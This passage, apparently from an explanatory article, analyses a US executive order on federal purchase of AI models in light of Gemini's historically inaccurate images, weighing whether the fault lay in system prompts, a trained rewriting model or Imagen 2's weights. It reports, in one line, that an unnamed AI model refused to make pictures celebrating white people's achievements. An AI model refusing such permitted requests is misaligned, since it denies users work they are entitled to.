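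The order does not name Gemini, but its three examples match the three subjects in the best-known post on X. It also states that "another AI model", also unnamed, refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people.

The order gives no evidence for the word "trained". Google used the word "tuned", which can also mean editing instructions. If a chat model was following a text like Grogan's, nobody had to train it to prefer diversity, and the order is wrong about the mechanism. The order is closest to right if Mike Solana's report is accurate, because he describes a rewriting model that Google trained on examples written to follow a diversity policy. Even then, the trained model would have written the prompts, and Imagen 2 would only have drawn what they described.

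"Prioritize" is also questionable because it implies that Google deliberately chose diversity over accuracy. A rule that didn't mention history would have produced the same pictures without any such choice.

The distinction matters in practice because the order applies to large language models that federal agencies buy, which it defines as models that generate "natural-language responses". That would cover Gemini's chat model but not Imagen 2. A model like Nano Banana, which generates both text and images, fits the definition better than Imagen 2. The order left the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal purchasing, to specify when agencies should apply the same principles to other kinds of AI.

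Agencies may buy only models that meet two principles. The first requires models to be truthful and prioritise "historical accuracy". The second requires neutrality and bars developers from intentionally building ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A diversity instruction could therefore break the neutrality principle if it is hidden from users.

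The order gave OMB 120 days to issue detailed guidance. The guidance had to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing any ideological judgments through the "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation" and, where practicable, avoid requiring them to hand over model weights. New contracts would have to include both principles, and a vendor that broke them and failed to correct the problem in a reasonable time would pay for its model's removal.

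How much such a disclosure would have revealed about Gemini depends on where the fault was. If the chat model had a diversity instruction, its system prompt would have shown it. If Google had trained the policy into a rewriting model, the system prompt might have looked harmless, and an agency would have needed the several pages of diversity text that Solana describes. If the fault was in Imagen 2's weights, only an evaluation that included historical subjects would have revealed it.
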